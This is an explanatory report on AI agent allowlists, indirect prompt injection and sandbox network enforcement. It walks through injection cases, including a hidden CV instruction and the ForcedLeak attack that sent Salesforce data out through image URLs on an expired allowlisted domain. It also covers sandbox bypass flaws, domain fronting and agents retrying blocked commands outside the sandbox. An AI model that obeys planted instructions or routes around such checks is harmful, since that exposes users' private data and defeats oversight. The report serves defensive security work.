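# Allowlisted sources and trusted content in AI agent deployments

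## The argument from approved sources

An allowlist is a list of permitted sources or destinations. Companies that deploy AI agents often use software to block them from opening any web domain, code repository or internal document that isn't on the list. They usually do this for security, because anyone who can put text in front of an agent has some chance of steering it, and a short list of respectable sources seems like a good way to keep such people out. Many deployers also argue that an agent restricted to a list will meet little or no hostile text and can therefore work with fewer checks.

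### Agents and planted instructions

An agent is a language model that reads content and acts through tools such as a browser, an email account or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). It works in a loop. *You Told Me to Do It* (2026), a study of how agents leak private data, divides this loop into observing, reasoning and acting. The agent observes the state of its environment, a planner chooses the next step, and a tool carries it out. The result becomes part of what the agent observes in the next round.

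After a few rounds, much of the text the model reads comes from sources other than the user. *IPI-proxy* (2026), which presents a testing tool for browsing agents, lists web pages, documents on corporate file shares, search results and the output of tool servers as the usual sources. A tool server is a program that offers an agent extra functions, such as searching a database, commonly through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

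Any of that text can carry an indirect prompt injection, which is a set of instructions planted in content the agent reads that the agent then follows as if they came from its user. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025). A recruiter asks a model to score CVs, and one candidate has hidden a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. The candidate can do this without any access to the recruiter's system.

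Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it against Bing's GPT-4 chat. Besides the obvious delivery routes, public web pages and emails, their original account included code in repositories and private document collections, such as the personal or documentation files that a model retrieves offline.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes the fault to a mismatch of authority. The author of a web page has the right to decide what the page says, and a tool provider decides what data the tool returns, but neither has the right to redefine the user's task. This matters for allowlists because a company that approves a documentation site accepts the owner's word about the product without meaning to give the owner a say in what the agent does with the company's email. The model cannot reliably keep these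 two kinds of authority apart.

### One stream of text

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes how the program around a model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the tools have returned into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Markers show where each part begins and what role it has, but nothing else separates the parts. The same attention mechanism, which weighs tokens against one another, runs over all of them.

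Programmers faced a similar problem with databases, where an attacker could type a command into a form field and have the database run it. Parameterised queries fixed this by guaranteeing that the database never interprets the field's contents as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, since a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and he thinks there may never be a complete fix.

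Developers can train a model to give marked instructions more weight, or label outside text as data. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, reports that these defences only partly reduce the risk. It cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which roughly one in four attacks on a GPT-4 agent succeeded, though GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the figure is a poor guide to current models. Better evidence comes from a study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, described in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) by Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". The study tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Most had originally reported an attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal) near zero. When attackers adapted to the defence, the rate rose above 90 percent for most of the twelve, and a group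 of human testers defeated them all.

Perfectly separating instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that false data can mislead even an agent that obeys only its user. For example, an agent that pays an invoice with an altered account number sends the money to the wrong account, even though the invoice contains no instructions for the agent.

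### Limits on reading and limits on sending

A deployer who cannot rely on the model to ignore planted text can try to keep the text away from it or limit the damage. Allowlists can help with both. A reading restriction limits where the agent's input may come from. A sending restriction limits where its requests and data may go, and is mainly used against exfiltration, the moving of private data to a place where an attacker can read it. An agent has to send a request to fetch a page, so one network rule often imposes both restrictions, and deployers easily confuse the two.

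A sending restriction can be useful even when every source is hostile, because it is designed for cases where someone may have already hijacked the agent. But a reading restriction protects the agent only to the extent that the permitted sources are free of planted text.

Deployers put several kinds of thing on these lists:

- domains, such as a supplier's website;
- repositories, the project folders in which programmers keep code and its history;
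- document stores, such as a wiki or a shared drive;
- tool servers, each of which may pass on content from many other places;
- senders, meaning the people or addresses whose email the agent may open.

Allowlist entries differ in how precisely they identify an author. A sender entry specifies one mailbox, while a domain entry allows every page under that domain, whoever wrote it.

### The case for the list

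In *Building Browser Agents*, Aram Vardanyan (2025) argues for strict allowlists, based on a year of running a browser agent in production at FillApp, the company he founded. He says a model cannot reliably tell a user's command from a malicious one on a page, and a second model that screens the pages can be manipulated by the same text. He adds that users who face constant permission requests start to approve them by habit. Because the agent may have access to banking and email, he considers even a 1 percent failure rate too high, and he concludes that safety has to come from code that the model cannot override.

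Domain allowlisting is one such piece of code. If an agent's job is to extract customer data and update Salesforce, a sales database, the system should let it reach only the two domains involved. Vardanyan writes that this keeps the agent from visiting attacker-controlled sites or sending data to third-party servers "regardless of any injected instructions it might encounter".

Read literally, the first half of the claim is about where the agent can go, and it holds as long as the block works. But permitted sites can still contain hostile text. Vardanyan himself warns of injections in the dynamic content of trusted websites, and the research agents he describes may read LinkedIn, where members write nearly everything. A deployer who infers that content is not adversarial because its source is approved is relying on an additional premise, the trusted-content assumption. Vardanyan's measurements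 cannot support that premise, since they cover task success, speed and cost.

An allowlist still reduces an agent's exposure to untargeted attacks. *Inside the lethal trifecta* (2026), Ross McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, cites a Google study of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The study found prompt injections that ranged from pranks to attempts at data theft, and malicious attempts rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026. Planting such text on the open web suits untargeted attackers, who write for any agent that happens to read it. A list of half a dozen sources keeps an agent away from nearly all the pages where they might plant it. A targeted attacker, who studies one deployment and writes for it, will start with the sources on the list.

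Nobody seems to have established how much protection approved sources provide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a practical guide, lists source restrictions, screening and tight limits on tools as the remedy for planted instructions. It notes that the literature it draws on contains no measured result for all three used together.

### What trusted input buys

Much of the appeal of approved sources is that a company can let an agent do more once its input counts as safe. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of attack.

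Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, either from a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check. Willison welcomed the rule and noted that "change state" extends it beyond data theft to any harm an agent can do with its tools.

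Two of Meta's examples give up [A] to keep the other two properties. An email assistant may read a private inbox and send messages on its own if it processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. An internal coding agent may access production systems and change them quickly, with little human involvement, if its developers filter every data source by author lineage, that is, by tracing who wrote the content.

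A company's agent might have [B] and [C] and read from approved websites. If the company counts those sites as untrustworthy input, the agent has all three properties and somebody must supervise it. If the company counts them as trusted, the agent no longer has [A] and may run unsupervised, even though its tools and the text it reads are the same. If the trusted-content assumption is wrong, the company is running an agent with all three properties without supervision, which the rule forbids.

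Another problem is that [A] allows only a yes or no answer. Removing 99 percent of the hostile text an agent would otherwise meet would be an excellent result, but a deployer who then ticks "no untrustworthy input" is ignoring the remaining 1 percent. Meta's coding example does ask for a check on authors, which is stricter than a list of domains, and Meta warns that designs that satisfy the rule can still fail.

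Others would restrict an agent even when it reads approved sources. David C recommends a principle from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. On this principle, an agent reading an approved website should have only the privileges the company would grant to the people who write on the site. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) tells security teams to assume that context is untrusted. Its worked example is a coding agent in a private repository, which is among the most trustworthy sources a company has. Some of the repository's content includes instructions to install an unapproved dependency (outside code that a program relies on) and disable a security test. OpenAI classes that content as low-trust input and relies on repository policies that block the change and permissions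 that let the agent propose a fix but not merge it.

McKerchar observes that pilot projects fail when companies restrict agents so much that they become useless, and that the abilities people want most are the ones that create the danger. He thinks a comprehensive restriction on where an agent can send data can avoid the trifecta entirely, but an agent that has to browse or call new services cannot work under a tight one. Restricting only what the agent can read would be very convenient if the central assumption behind it were sound.

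### Four links and a worked example

A software company might use a single agent for support and engineering. The agent can look up customer records, send replies to customers and push small fixes to the company's code. No one approves its individual actions, because it reads from only six sources, all of which the security team has approved.

| Approved source | What the agent reads there | Whom the company had in mind |
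| --- | --- | --- |
| A vendor's documentation site | Manuals for software the company buys | The vendor |
| github.com | Code, bug reports and release notes of outside projects | GitHub and the projects' maintainers |
| A package registry | Ready-made code libraries and their descriptions | The registry's operator and known publishers |
| The company wiki | Procedures and design notes | Staff |
| A shared drive | Contracts, reports, spreadsheets | Staff |
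| The support ticket queue | Customers' questions and attachments | The support desk |

For the claim that this agent meets no adversarial input, four things have to be true:

1. The agent reads only listed sources.
2. Each source is still run by the party that was approved.
3. Only trusted people write there.
4. Those people, their accounts and their own suppliers are sound.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Link 1 fails if the browser checks the list but the shell does not, and a routine command fetches a file from an unlisted source, even though nothing is wrong with the six sources. Link 2 fails if the vendor lets its domain name lapse and a stranger registers it. The agent then reads the stranger's manual, even though the list works as designed. Link 3 fails on github.com because outsiders can file bug reports on public projects, even though the operator has not changed. Link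 4 fails if the wiki admits only staff but a thief uses an employee's password to write as that employee.

Evidence for one link is therefore not evidence for another. A thorough test of the network filter, for example, supports only link 1. Link 1 has to hold once for the whole deployment, but links 2 to 4 have to hold for each of six sources, which makes nineteen conditions. If each had an independent 99 percent chance of holding for a year (a made-up figure, and real failures are not independent), the chance of all nineteen holding would be about 83 percent. Link 3 cannot hold for the ticket queue, because the queue exists so that people outside the company can write in it.

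Researchers who build defences for web agents tend to accept some links in the argument and reject others, and two designs from 2026 both accept link 2 and reject link 3. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) explicitly assumes that the site owner is honest. It argues that half of all internet traffic goes to 3,000 domains, mostly run by established organisations with strong reasons not to compromise their own content, and it suggests using a list of trusted domains in practice. But it does not trust anything on the page that the owner cannot vouch for, including reviews, comments and listings from elsewhere. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction. It trusts the operator but counts commenters, third-party sellers and advertisers as possible attackers, whether their content arrives through a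 web page or an API.

Document collections have received less scrutiny. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most published work treats the content a model retrieves from them as trusted. For the wiki and the shared drive, this amounts to accepting links 2, 3 and 4 without an argument.

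## How an allowlist is enforced

Link 1 is the condition that the agent reads only listed sources. A deployer can check this link more directly than the others because it concerns the deployer's own machines, not other people's websites. Coding agents are a useful example because their vendors publish fairly detailed accounts of how the controls work and what they don't cover.

### One request, step by step

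Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that runs shell commands on a programmer's own machine. It can run them in a sandbox, where the operating system limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. Suppose the software company's agent works this way and issues a command to download a page of the vendor's manual. In its documentation, Anthropic describes roughly this sequence:

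1. The command has no direct route to the network. On Linux it runs in a separate network space with no outside connection. On a Mac, the operating system blocks every connection except the one to a proxy, a program that relays traffic for other programs.
2. The proxy runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The command asks it to connect to the vendor's hostname, the part of a web address that identifies the server.
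3. The proxy compares that hostname with the allowed and denied domains.
4. If the hostname is allowed, the proxy looks up its numerical address. It refuses names that lead only back to the user's own machine or to similar local addresses, and connects to the rest.
5. If the hostname isn't on either list, the proxy may refuse it, or Claude Code may ask a person or a second model to decide.

Programs that ignore the proxy, such as most database drivers, can't connect from inside the sandbox, even to an allowed host. A security control should fail by blocking connections, but the block tempts developers to run such programs outside the sandbox.

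According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, "no domains are pre-allowed", and Claude Code asks the user the first time a command needs a new one. The user can allow the host for the current session or permanently. A company might start with six approved sources and find a few months later that the list also contains domains its developers approved without much thought while trying to get something to build. Vardanyan's worry about people approving requests by habit therefore applies to the list itself.

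The list is fixed only if the deployer turns on one of two settings. The first makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts instead of prompting the user. The second, which only administrators can set, does the same and also ignores domains that developers have added. Anthropic states that if neither is on and the user has chosen the mode that skips permission prompts, commands can reach unlisted hosts, except those on the denied list. In auto mode, Claude names the extra hosts that a command needs, and a separate classifier model reviews them with the command. Approval lasts only while that command runs.

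The initial allowlist also depends on where the agent runs. Claude Code sessions in Anthropic's cloud begin with a default allowlist, so a company that moves its agent from a laptop to the cloud may inherit entries that nobody at the company chose.

### Hostnames, wildcards and full addresses

Vendors interpret list entries differently. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the entry `example.com` matches only that host. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that `*.example.com` matches subdomains such as `api.example.com` but not `example.com` itself, and that `**.example.com` matches both. In GitHub's 2025 documentation for its Copilot coding agent, a plain domain entry covers the domain and all its subdomains. A security team that copied a plain entry from Codex to Copilot would also have approved every subdomain, and on shared hosting those subdomains may belong to strangers.

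Proxies usually can't match on a full web address, which would be more precise than a host name because it can identify a single project or page. Most websites encrypt their traffic with TLS, the protocol behind https addresses. A program has to give the proxy the host name, but the rest of the address, the type of request and the page itself are encrypted. The company's proxy can therefore allow or block its agent's access to github.com as a whole, but it can't let the agent read the three projects the company uses while blocking a repository that someone created yesterday.

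GitHub's *Agentic Workflow Firewall* can filter by URL path, but the proxy has to decrypt the traffic first. Encryption also makes it harder to limit what a request may do. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Network Proxy* that Codex's read-only network mode turns off SOCKS5, a general method of relaying connections, because the proxy can't inspect an encrypted tunnel to check whether an operation only reads data.

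The proxy relies on the hostname supplied by the program. Anthropic warns that code inside the sandbox could use this to reach hosts outside the list, for example through domain fronting, in which a connection appears to go to one site but actually goes to another. Whoever controls a domain name can also change the IP address it points to. Codex looks up the address before it allows a connection and blocks names that lead to private networks. OpenAI calls this a best-effort check that reduces the risk without eliminating it, and advises deployers who expect hostile DNS records to add controls at a lower layer of the network.

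A deployer can replace Claude Code's proxy with one that decrypts and inspects traffic. This requires a certificate inside the sandbox so that programs accept the decryption. The replacement must also do all the filtering, because Claude Code's own domain lists and prompts no longer apply to traffic that goes to it. A team could install a stricter proxy, forget to copy the allowlist into it, and end up with no allowlist at all. Anthropic also has an experimental setting that decrypts traffic at the built-in proxy, but it is meant to keep passwords and access tokens from the agent and adds no content filtering.

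### Tools outside the sandbox

The list of allowed domains in Claude Code's sandbox applies to shell commands and any programs they start. The agent can also read the web through two built-in tools, WebFetch and WebSearch, which follow separate permission rules. Anthropic states that neither the sandbox's list nor the strict setting that makes the proxy refuse unlisted hosts limits WebFetch. However, allowing a domain for WebFetch also opens it to shell commands.

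Local tool servers also run outside the sandbox, with the user's full access. So do hooks, which are commands that Claude Code runs automatically at set points in its work.

This could easily break link 1 for the software company. Its security team enters the six sources in the sandbox settings and confirms that a shell command can't reach anything else. A customer then sends a support ticket with a link in it. If the permission rules let WebFetch open any domain, the agent can read the linked page without the request going through the sandbox's proxy. The team's test didn't catch this because it covered only shell commands.

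The web tool's own check can also fail. OSV's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a fault in how Claude Code verified trusted domains for WebFetch. The fault, rated 7.1 out of 10 for severity in the entry, could have allowed automatic requests to domains that an attacker controlled. Testing only the shell's proxy would not have revealed it.

GitHub reports the same gap in the firewall for Copilot's coding agent. The firewall covers processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, but not tool servers or the configured setup steps that prepare its environment. GitHub also says that sophisticated attacks may bypass the firewall.

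Shell commands can also run outside Claude Code's sandbox. The sandbox is off by default, and if it is turned on but a required component is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands outside the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it outside. The permission mode determines who approves the retry, and a rule written earlier to avoid prompts for a familiar command approves it automatically. Administrators can require the sandbox, make Claude Code exit if the sandbox can't start, and forbid retries outside it. Developers can still add to the list of commands that always run outside the sandbox.

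To put the shell, the web tools and the local tool servers behind one boundary, Anthropic recommends running the entire Claude Code process inside a container, a virtual machine or the separate sandbox program it publishes. This is probably the better design for a deployer who wants to make a claim about the whole agent, because only one list has to be kept correct. A tool server on someone else's machine can still fetch whatever its operator allows.

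### Codex and the setup phase

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes how Codex's cloud version runs each task in two phases. Setup scripts run first, with full internet access, so that they can install the software the project needs. The agent then takes over, with no internet access by default. Passwords and keys the deployer configured for setup are removed before the agent starts.

During the agent phase, a deployer can allow internet access only to sites the deployer lists, to a preset list of common software sources, or to the whole internet. The deployer can also allow only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which ordinarily fetch information, and block the types that ordinarily submit it. A GET request can still send some data out.

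Offline by default is a strong sending restriction but a weaker reading restriction, because the agent can read the files that the setup scripts downloaded, and those scripts could download from anywhere. OpenAI gives a dependency's README as an example of content that can carry an injection. An offline agent may therefore follow instructions from an unlisted source that was fetched during setup. For link 1 to hold, the deployer needs to restrict the setup scripts to the allowlist too, or supply an environment that someone has already checked.

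On a programmer's own machine, Codex also runs commands without network access by default. The domain list is part of a separate proxy feature, which is off by default too. According to OpenAI's documentation, turning on network access without the proxy gives those commands unrestricted access, so a domain list would have no effect.

Codex controls web search separately from network access, so an agent with its network access switched off can still read text from the open web. By default, Codex searches an index of pages that OpenAI has already collected instead of opening pages live. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to planted instructions but tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

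### Lists that change with the task

A fixed list has to cover everything the agent might do, so the software company's agent can read package descriptions while it answers a billing question, even though it doesn't need them. Google's design for Chrome is meant to avoid this by computing a list for each task.

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls these lists Agent Origin Sets. An origin is a combination of protocol, hostname and port, and roughly corresponds to one website. When the agent's planning model proposes to visit an origin, a separate gating function decides whether it is relevant to the user's task. The agent may read content from origins in a read-only set, and may also click and type on those in a read-writable set. The browser withholds everything else from the model, including ads and other frames that a relevant page embeds from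 irrelevant sites.

The planner can't add an origin to the list without the gating function's approval. Google doesn't expose this function to web content, so that text on a page can't get the page's own origin added. If the planner makes up a web address, a fixed rule checks that the address is already publicly known, since a made-up address could carry private data.

For a shopping task, this would give the agent a few relevant shops instead of the whole web. But link 1 would then depend on a judgement of relevance. A security team can read a fixed list and object to an entry, but it can check a computed list only with records of what the gating function allowed and some measure of how often the function was wrong. A relevant shop may also carry reviews by strangers, which Parker names as a route for injections.

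Google also released less than the full design. Parker writes that the first version tracks only the read-writable set, so it lacked the reading restriction that matters most for link 1. A few weeks later, in late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents for *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*. They demonstrated a complete theft of data from one site by another only in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, but found that the preconditions for such an attack also existed in Chrome with Gemini, if an injection succeeded. Their result shows why a deployer should ask which parts of a published design are running, though it doesn't show that Agent Origin Sets would fail once Google has built both sets.

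### Two periods without enforcement

Correct settings aren't enough if the software doesn't apply them. Claude Code's network sandbox became generally available on 20 October 2025. Anthropic's launch post, *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), stated that sandboxing "ensures that even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". Because of two flaws in the product that day, the sandbox could not always provide that isolation.

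The first of the two flaws to be fixed was CVE-2025-66479. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes it to a bug in the sandbox's logic. If a policy listed no allowed domains, the software didn't properly enforce the network restriction, so a deployer who had written the strictest possible policy could have had no restriction at all. The flaw affected versions of Anthropic's sandbox-runtime library before 0.0.16, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* dates the fix to 26 November, 37 days after launch.

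The flaw has a severity score of 1.8 out of 10 in the record. A team that ranks updates by severity would have delayed this one, although the flaw removed link 1 for anyone relying on an empty list. The record also names the library, not Claude Code. Aonan Guan, a security researcher, complained to SecurityWeek that users of the affected setting could not have known their sandbox was "effectively off" and were not notified afterwards.

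Guan disclosed the other flaw in May 2026. An error in how the software handled hostnames allowed connections to hosts that the policy should have blocked. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its own team found the flaw and shipped a fix in version 2.1.88 on 31 March 2026, before Guan reported the flaw on 3 April. Guan puts the fix in version 2.1.90. By Anthropic's dates, the flaw lasted 162 days. Anthropic didn't assign the flaw a CVE number or mention it in the release notes, so a deployer who follows CVEs and release notes would have missed it.

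Neither flaw required a mistake by the deployer, and there is no public evidence of how many deployments either exposed. Anthropic describes the sandbox more cautiously in its current documentation than in the launch post, calling it "not a complete isolation boundary".

### Evidence that the list holds

Before testing anything, a deployer needs an inventory of every tool that can fetch content. The University of Vermont publishes one for its Claude Code users, a table that matches each control to the tools it governs and notes whether users can override it. If the software company ran its agent on Claude Code with the default boundaries, its own inventory might look like this:

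| What can fetch content | What limits it | A useful test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shell commands | The sandbox's proxy and domain list | Have the agent request an unlisted host from the shell |
| WebFetch and WebSearch | Permission rules | Have the agent open an unlisted page, then search for it |
| Local tool servers for the wiki, drive and tickets | Each server's own settings | Ask each server for a document that links or redirects to an unlisted site |
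| Hooks and helper programs | The user's own access rights | Read their code and record where they connect |

The tests have to run inside the agent's sandbox. Anthropic notes that a command the user types at Claude Code's shell prompt usually runs outside the sandbox, so its result may not apply to the commands the agent runs. Codex has a command that runs any program under its sandbox. For either product, a good test includes a listed host that should be reachable and an unlisted one that shouldn't, because a broken network connection would also make the unlisted host unreachable.

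Logs of refused requests add evidence from ordinary use. When Copilot's firewall blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change that lists the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. Codex can record denials during a sandbox test on a Mac, but its general activity logging is off by default.

An empty log may mean that the agent never tried to leave the list, or that the filter isn't running. A deployer can tell which by regularly making a harmless forbidden request and checking that the log records it. Requests that bypass the proxy won't appear in its log, so the deployer also needs a record from outside the proxy, such as the company firewall's list of every host that the agent's machine contacted. The deployer needs to explain any hostname in that record that isn't on the allowlist.

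Settings need the same attention as network traffic. Claude Code merges some lists from several files, and unless an administrator locks them, a developer or even a repository's own settings file can widen the policy. The test evidence should therefore include the software version and the policy in force during the test, and it goes out of date when either changes.

A simple test would have exposed CVE-2025-66479 on the first day, because an ordinary request that should have failed would have gone through. The flaw Guan disclosed was harder to find because the filter still refused ordinary unlisted names. A deployer can't test for every fault of that kind, but can put a second filter outside the machine, preferably one built on different software, so that a single bug is less likely to defeat both.

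## Approved domains that expire, change owner or are compromised

Link 2 is the condition that each source is still run by the party the deployer approved. A filter that compares hostnames can't check this, because a hostname stays the same when its owner changes.

Domain registrations are short "leases" that the holder has to keep renewing (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023, *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*). If the holder of a .com name stops paying, the name typically passes through several grace stages that last about 80 days in total (Thottungal Valapu, Jonker and colleagues, 2026, *Zombies in Alternate Realities*). After that anyone can register it, and some buyers wait to take valuable names at the moment of deletion.

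An allowlist entry usually has no end date, so an agent may rely for years on a single look at the vendor's site. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues studied other systems that check a domain only once. Maven Central, a registry of Java packages, asks publishers to prove that they control a domain before they can publish under its name. The domain registration has since ended for about 15 percent of the registry's 31,853 domain-based names. The figure is 24 percent for a service that links domains to cryptocurrency wallets, but only about 3 percent for the certificates of newly registered websites, because certificates expire. A newer version of the wallet service avoids the problem by checking the domain at every use.

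A company can't apply these percentages to its own allowlist, because established suppliers probably keep their domains longer than people experimenting with cryptocurrency. But an allowlist has the same design as the two systems with the worst results.

### ForcedLeak

In September 2025, Noma Security, which sells protection for AI agents, disclosed an attack it called ForcedLeak, which used an expired domain on an approved list to send data out of Salesforce. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity score as 9.4 out of 10.

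Salesforce's Web-to-Lead is a public enquiry form that saves what visitors type in a company's customer database. Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, can read those entries. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes how Noma's researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which accepts long text. When an employee later asked Agentforce about the enquiry, the agent followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's. It looked up data about sales leads and put it in the web address of an image in its reply. Requesting the image would send the data to whoever ran the server at that address.

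Salesforce had a content security policy that should have stopped the request. Such a policy limits which hosts a page may load images and other material from, so it can also restrict where data is sent. Salesforce's policy still allowed my-salesforce-cms.com, an expired domain that anyone could buy for as little as $5. Willison writes in *ForcedLeak* that the researchers registered it themselves.

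The instructions in ForcedLeak came from user-generated content submitted through a web form, which is a failure of link 3. The data was then sent to the expired domain. The agent never read anything from that domain, so the case shows link 2 failing on a list of destinations, rather than a lapsed source feeding instructions to an agent. Noma said that stealing the data "would have been impossible" without the gap in the policy, so an accurate list would have prevented the theft even though the agent was already following a stranger's instructions.

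The software company in the worked example could be worse off than Salesforce's customers were. If one network rule controls both what its agent reads and where it sends data, a stranger who registers the vendor's lapsed domain can plant instructions in the manual, without needing a web form, and receive the stolen data at the same domain.

Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce acknowledged the report on 31 July. Salesforce began enforcing a new control, Trusted URLs, on 8 September, 42 days after the report, and Noma published its findings on 25 September. Salesforce also recovered the domain. Neither Martin nor The Hacker News reports any criminal use of the flaw or says how long the domain had been available before Noma found it.

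With Trusted URLs, an administrator at each customer must approve an outside address before an agent can call it or link to it. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* explains that entries can contain wildcards and apply to the customer's whole Salesforce organisation, not only to its agents. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* instructs administrators to enter a name and an address and click Save, with no step for setting an end date or a review. The fix closed the route Noma used, but each customer now has its own list, and a domain on that list can expire in the same way.

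### How control changes hands

Large companies have also forgotten to renew domains. *Quantification and Modeling of Broken Links Prevalence in Hyper Traffic Websites Homepages* (2024) lists lapses at Microsoft in 1999 and 2003 and at Google Argentina in 2021, all without serious harm. The risk is probably greater when a product or company has closed, because nobody has much reason to keep paying for the domain. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* (2025) describes an analytics service that shut down in 2014. Attackers later registered its domain and used it to serve card-stealing code to more than 40 online shops.

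Carlini and colleagues calculated what it would cost an attacker to exploit expired domains on a long list. Many image datasets used to train AI models are lists of web addresses, so each user downloads the images again, possibly years after someone compiled the list. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.05 percent. Older datasets had a larger share of images on expired domains: 6.5 percent in one from 2010, compared with 0.7 percent in LAION-400M, which dates from 2021.

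The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack, and their study concerned training data, not agents. The study does show that a list of addresses becomes less trustworthy with age even if nobody edits it. An allowlist of six sources is a harder target because the attacker has to wait for one of those six domains to lapse and can't buy the cheapest lapsed domain from a list of millions.

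*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) found 1,379 invalid links in public registries of tool servers for AI agents. Of these, 212 links, or 15 percent of the invalid links, led to deleted GitHub accounts whose names anyone could register again. Another 304 led to renamed accounts whose old names an attacker could claim. A deployer who had approved one of these addresses would be trusting whoever claimed the account name next. Companies' own allowlists may contain fewer such links.

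A sale is harder to detect than an expiry because the registration continues, its date doesn't change, and public records usually hide the holder's name. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues could not detect such sales in their data, so their figures probably understate how often control changes. They also describe a recent case where someone bought the company behind a WordPress plugin with more than 20,000 active installations, then released new versions containing a backdoor. The targets were websites, not agents, but the buyer acquired the trust of existing users along with the product. Anyone who had approved the plugin's publisher would have had no technical sign of the change.

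An attacker can also take over a subdomain while the owner keeps the rest of the domain. Suppose the vendor runs a conference site on a cloud service and points events.vendor.com at it. After the conference, the vendor gives up the cloud resource but forgets to delete the DNS record. If the cloud provider lets another customer claim the old resource name, that customer controls what appears at the vendor's subdomain.

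Frieß, Gattermayer and colleagues (2024), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks*, monitored cloud-hosted addresses for three years, starting with 1.5 million and ending with 3.1 million. They found 20,904 hijacks of this kind, a third of which lasted more than 65 days. The victims included 31 percent of Fortune 500 companies. Attackers used three-quarters of the hijacked addresses to raise their own pages in search rankings, exploiting search engines' trust in the parent domain. A deployer who allowlists `*.vendor.com` extends the same trust to every forgotten subdomain. Listing exact hostnames greatly reduces this exposure. Checking for a valid certificate does not prevent the problem, because some hijackers obtained one.

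Finally, an attacker may break into the web server or the owner's account at the registrar, the company through which the owner holds the domain. Van Hove, van der Ham-de Vos and van Rijswijk-Deij (2026), in *Domijn*, found that the registrars they studied had relatively effective basic security but fell short on more advanced measures, such as proper two-factor authentication. If the attacker breaks into the web server, the approved party still holds the domain, so checking ownership won't reveal the break-in.

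### How long an attacker has between checks

No single remedy covers all of these cases. The table is based on daily checks for registrations and checks every 90 days for the rest. These intervals are illustrative and not an industry standard.

| Remedy | What it can catch | Time an attacker could still have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daily check of registrations | Expiry and re-registration | About a day, plus the time to react; no limit after a sale, a subdomain hijack or a break-in at the website |
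| Re-approval every 90 days | Any change the reviewer recognises | Up to 90 days, or longer if the reviewer misses it |
| Removal of entries unused for 90 days | Forgotten entries | Up to 90 days after the last use, or longer if the attacker's own traffic counts as use |
| Pinned copies of pages | Later changes to those pages | None until the next refresh; hostile text accepted then stays until someone replaces it |

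**Expiry monitoring** works well for catching lapsed domains. The 80-day process gives a deployer who checks weekly about eleven chances to notice that a .com name has expired before a stranger can register it. After that, the deployer may have very little time to react. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (2026) examined 1.16 million domains used in attacks and found that 7.4 percent were discovered within a day of registration and 30 percent within a week. A deployer who checks monthly could therefore give an attacker several weeks to use the domain.

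The most useful test compares a domain's current registration date with the date the deployer approved it. If the registration date is later, the original registration ended. *What Gets Measured Gets Managed* proposes a similar rule for websites, which blocks material from domains registered after a chosen date, and notes that the rule also covers domains in content security policies. Such a rule could have caught the domain in ForcedLeak as soon as someone registered it again. Blocking all domains less than 30 days old would be weaker, because the median attack domain was already 60 days old when it was discovered. The registration date is also hard to obtain from some country registries. Thottungal Valapu and colleagues found that responses to queries about .de names omit it and that .ee had no server for such queries.

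**Periodic re-approval** can catch a sale if the reviewer asks who runs the source now. If reviews happen every 90 days, an attacker whose change persists has an average of 45 days before the next one, and a hijack that lasts 15 days has about a one in six chance of overlapping with a review. Domains tend to lapse just after an anniversary of their registration, so a deployer who checks only once a year should schedule the check by each domain's renewal date.

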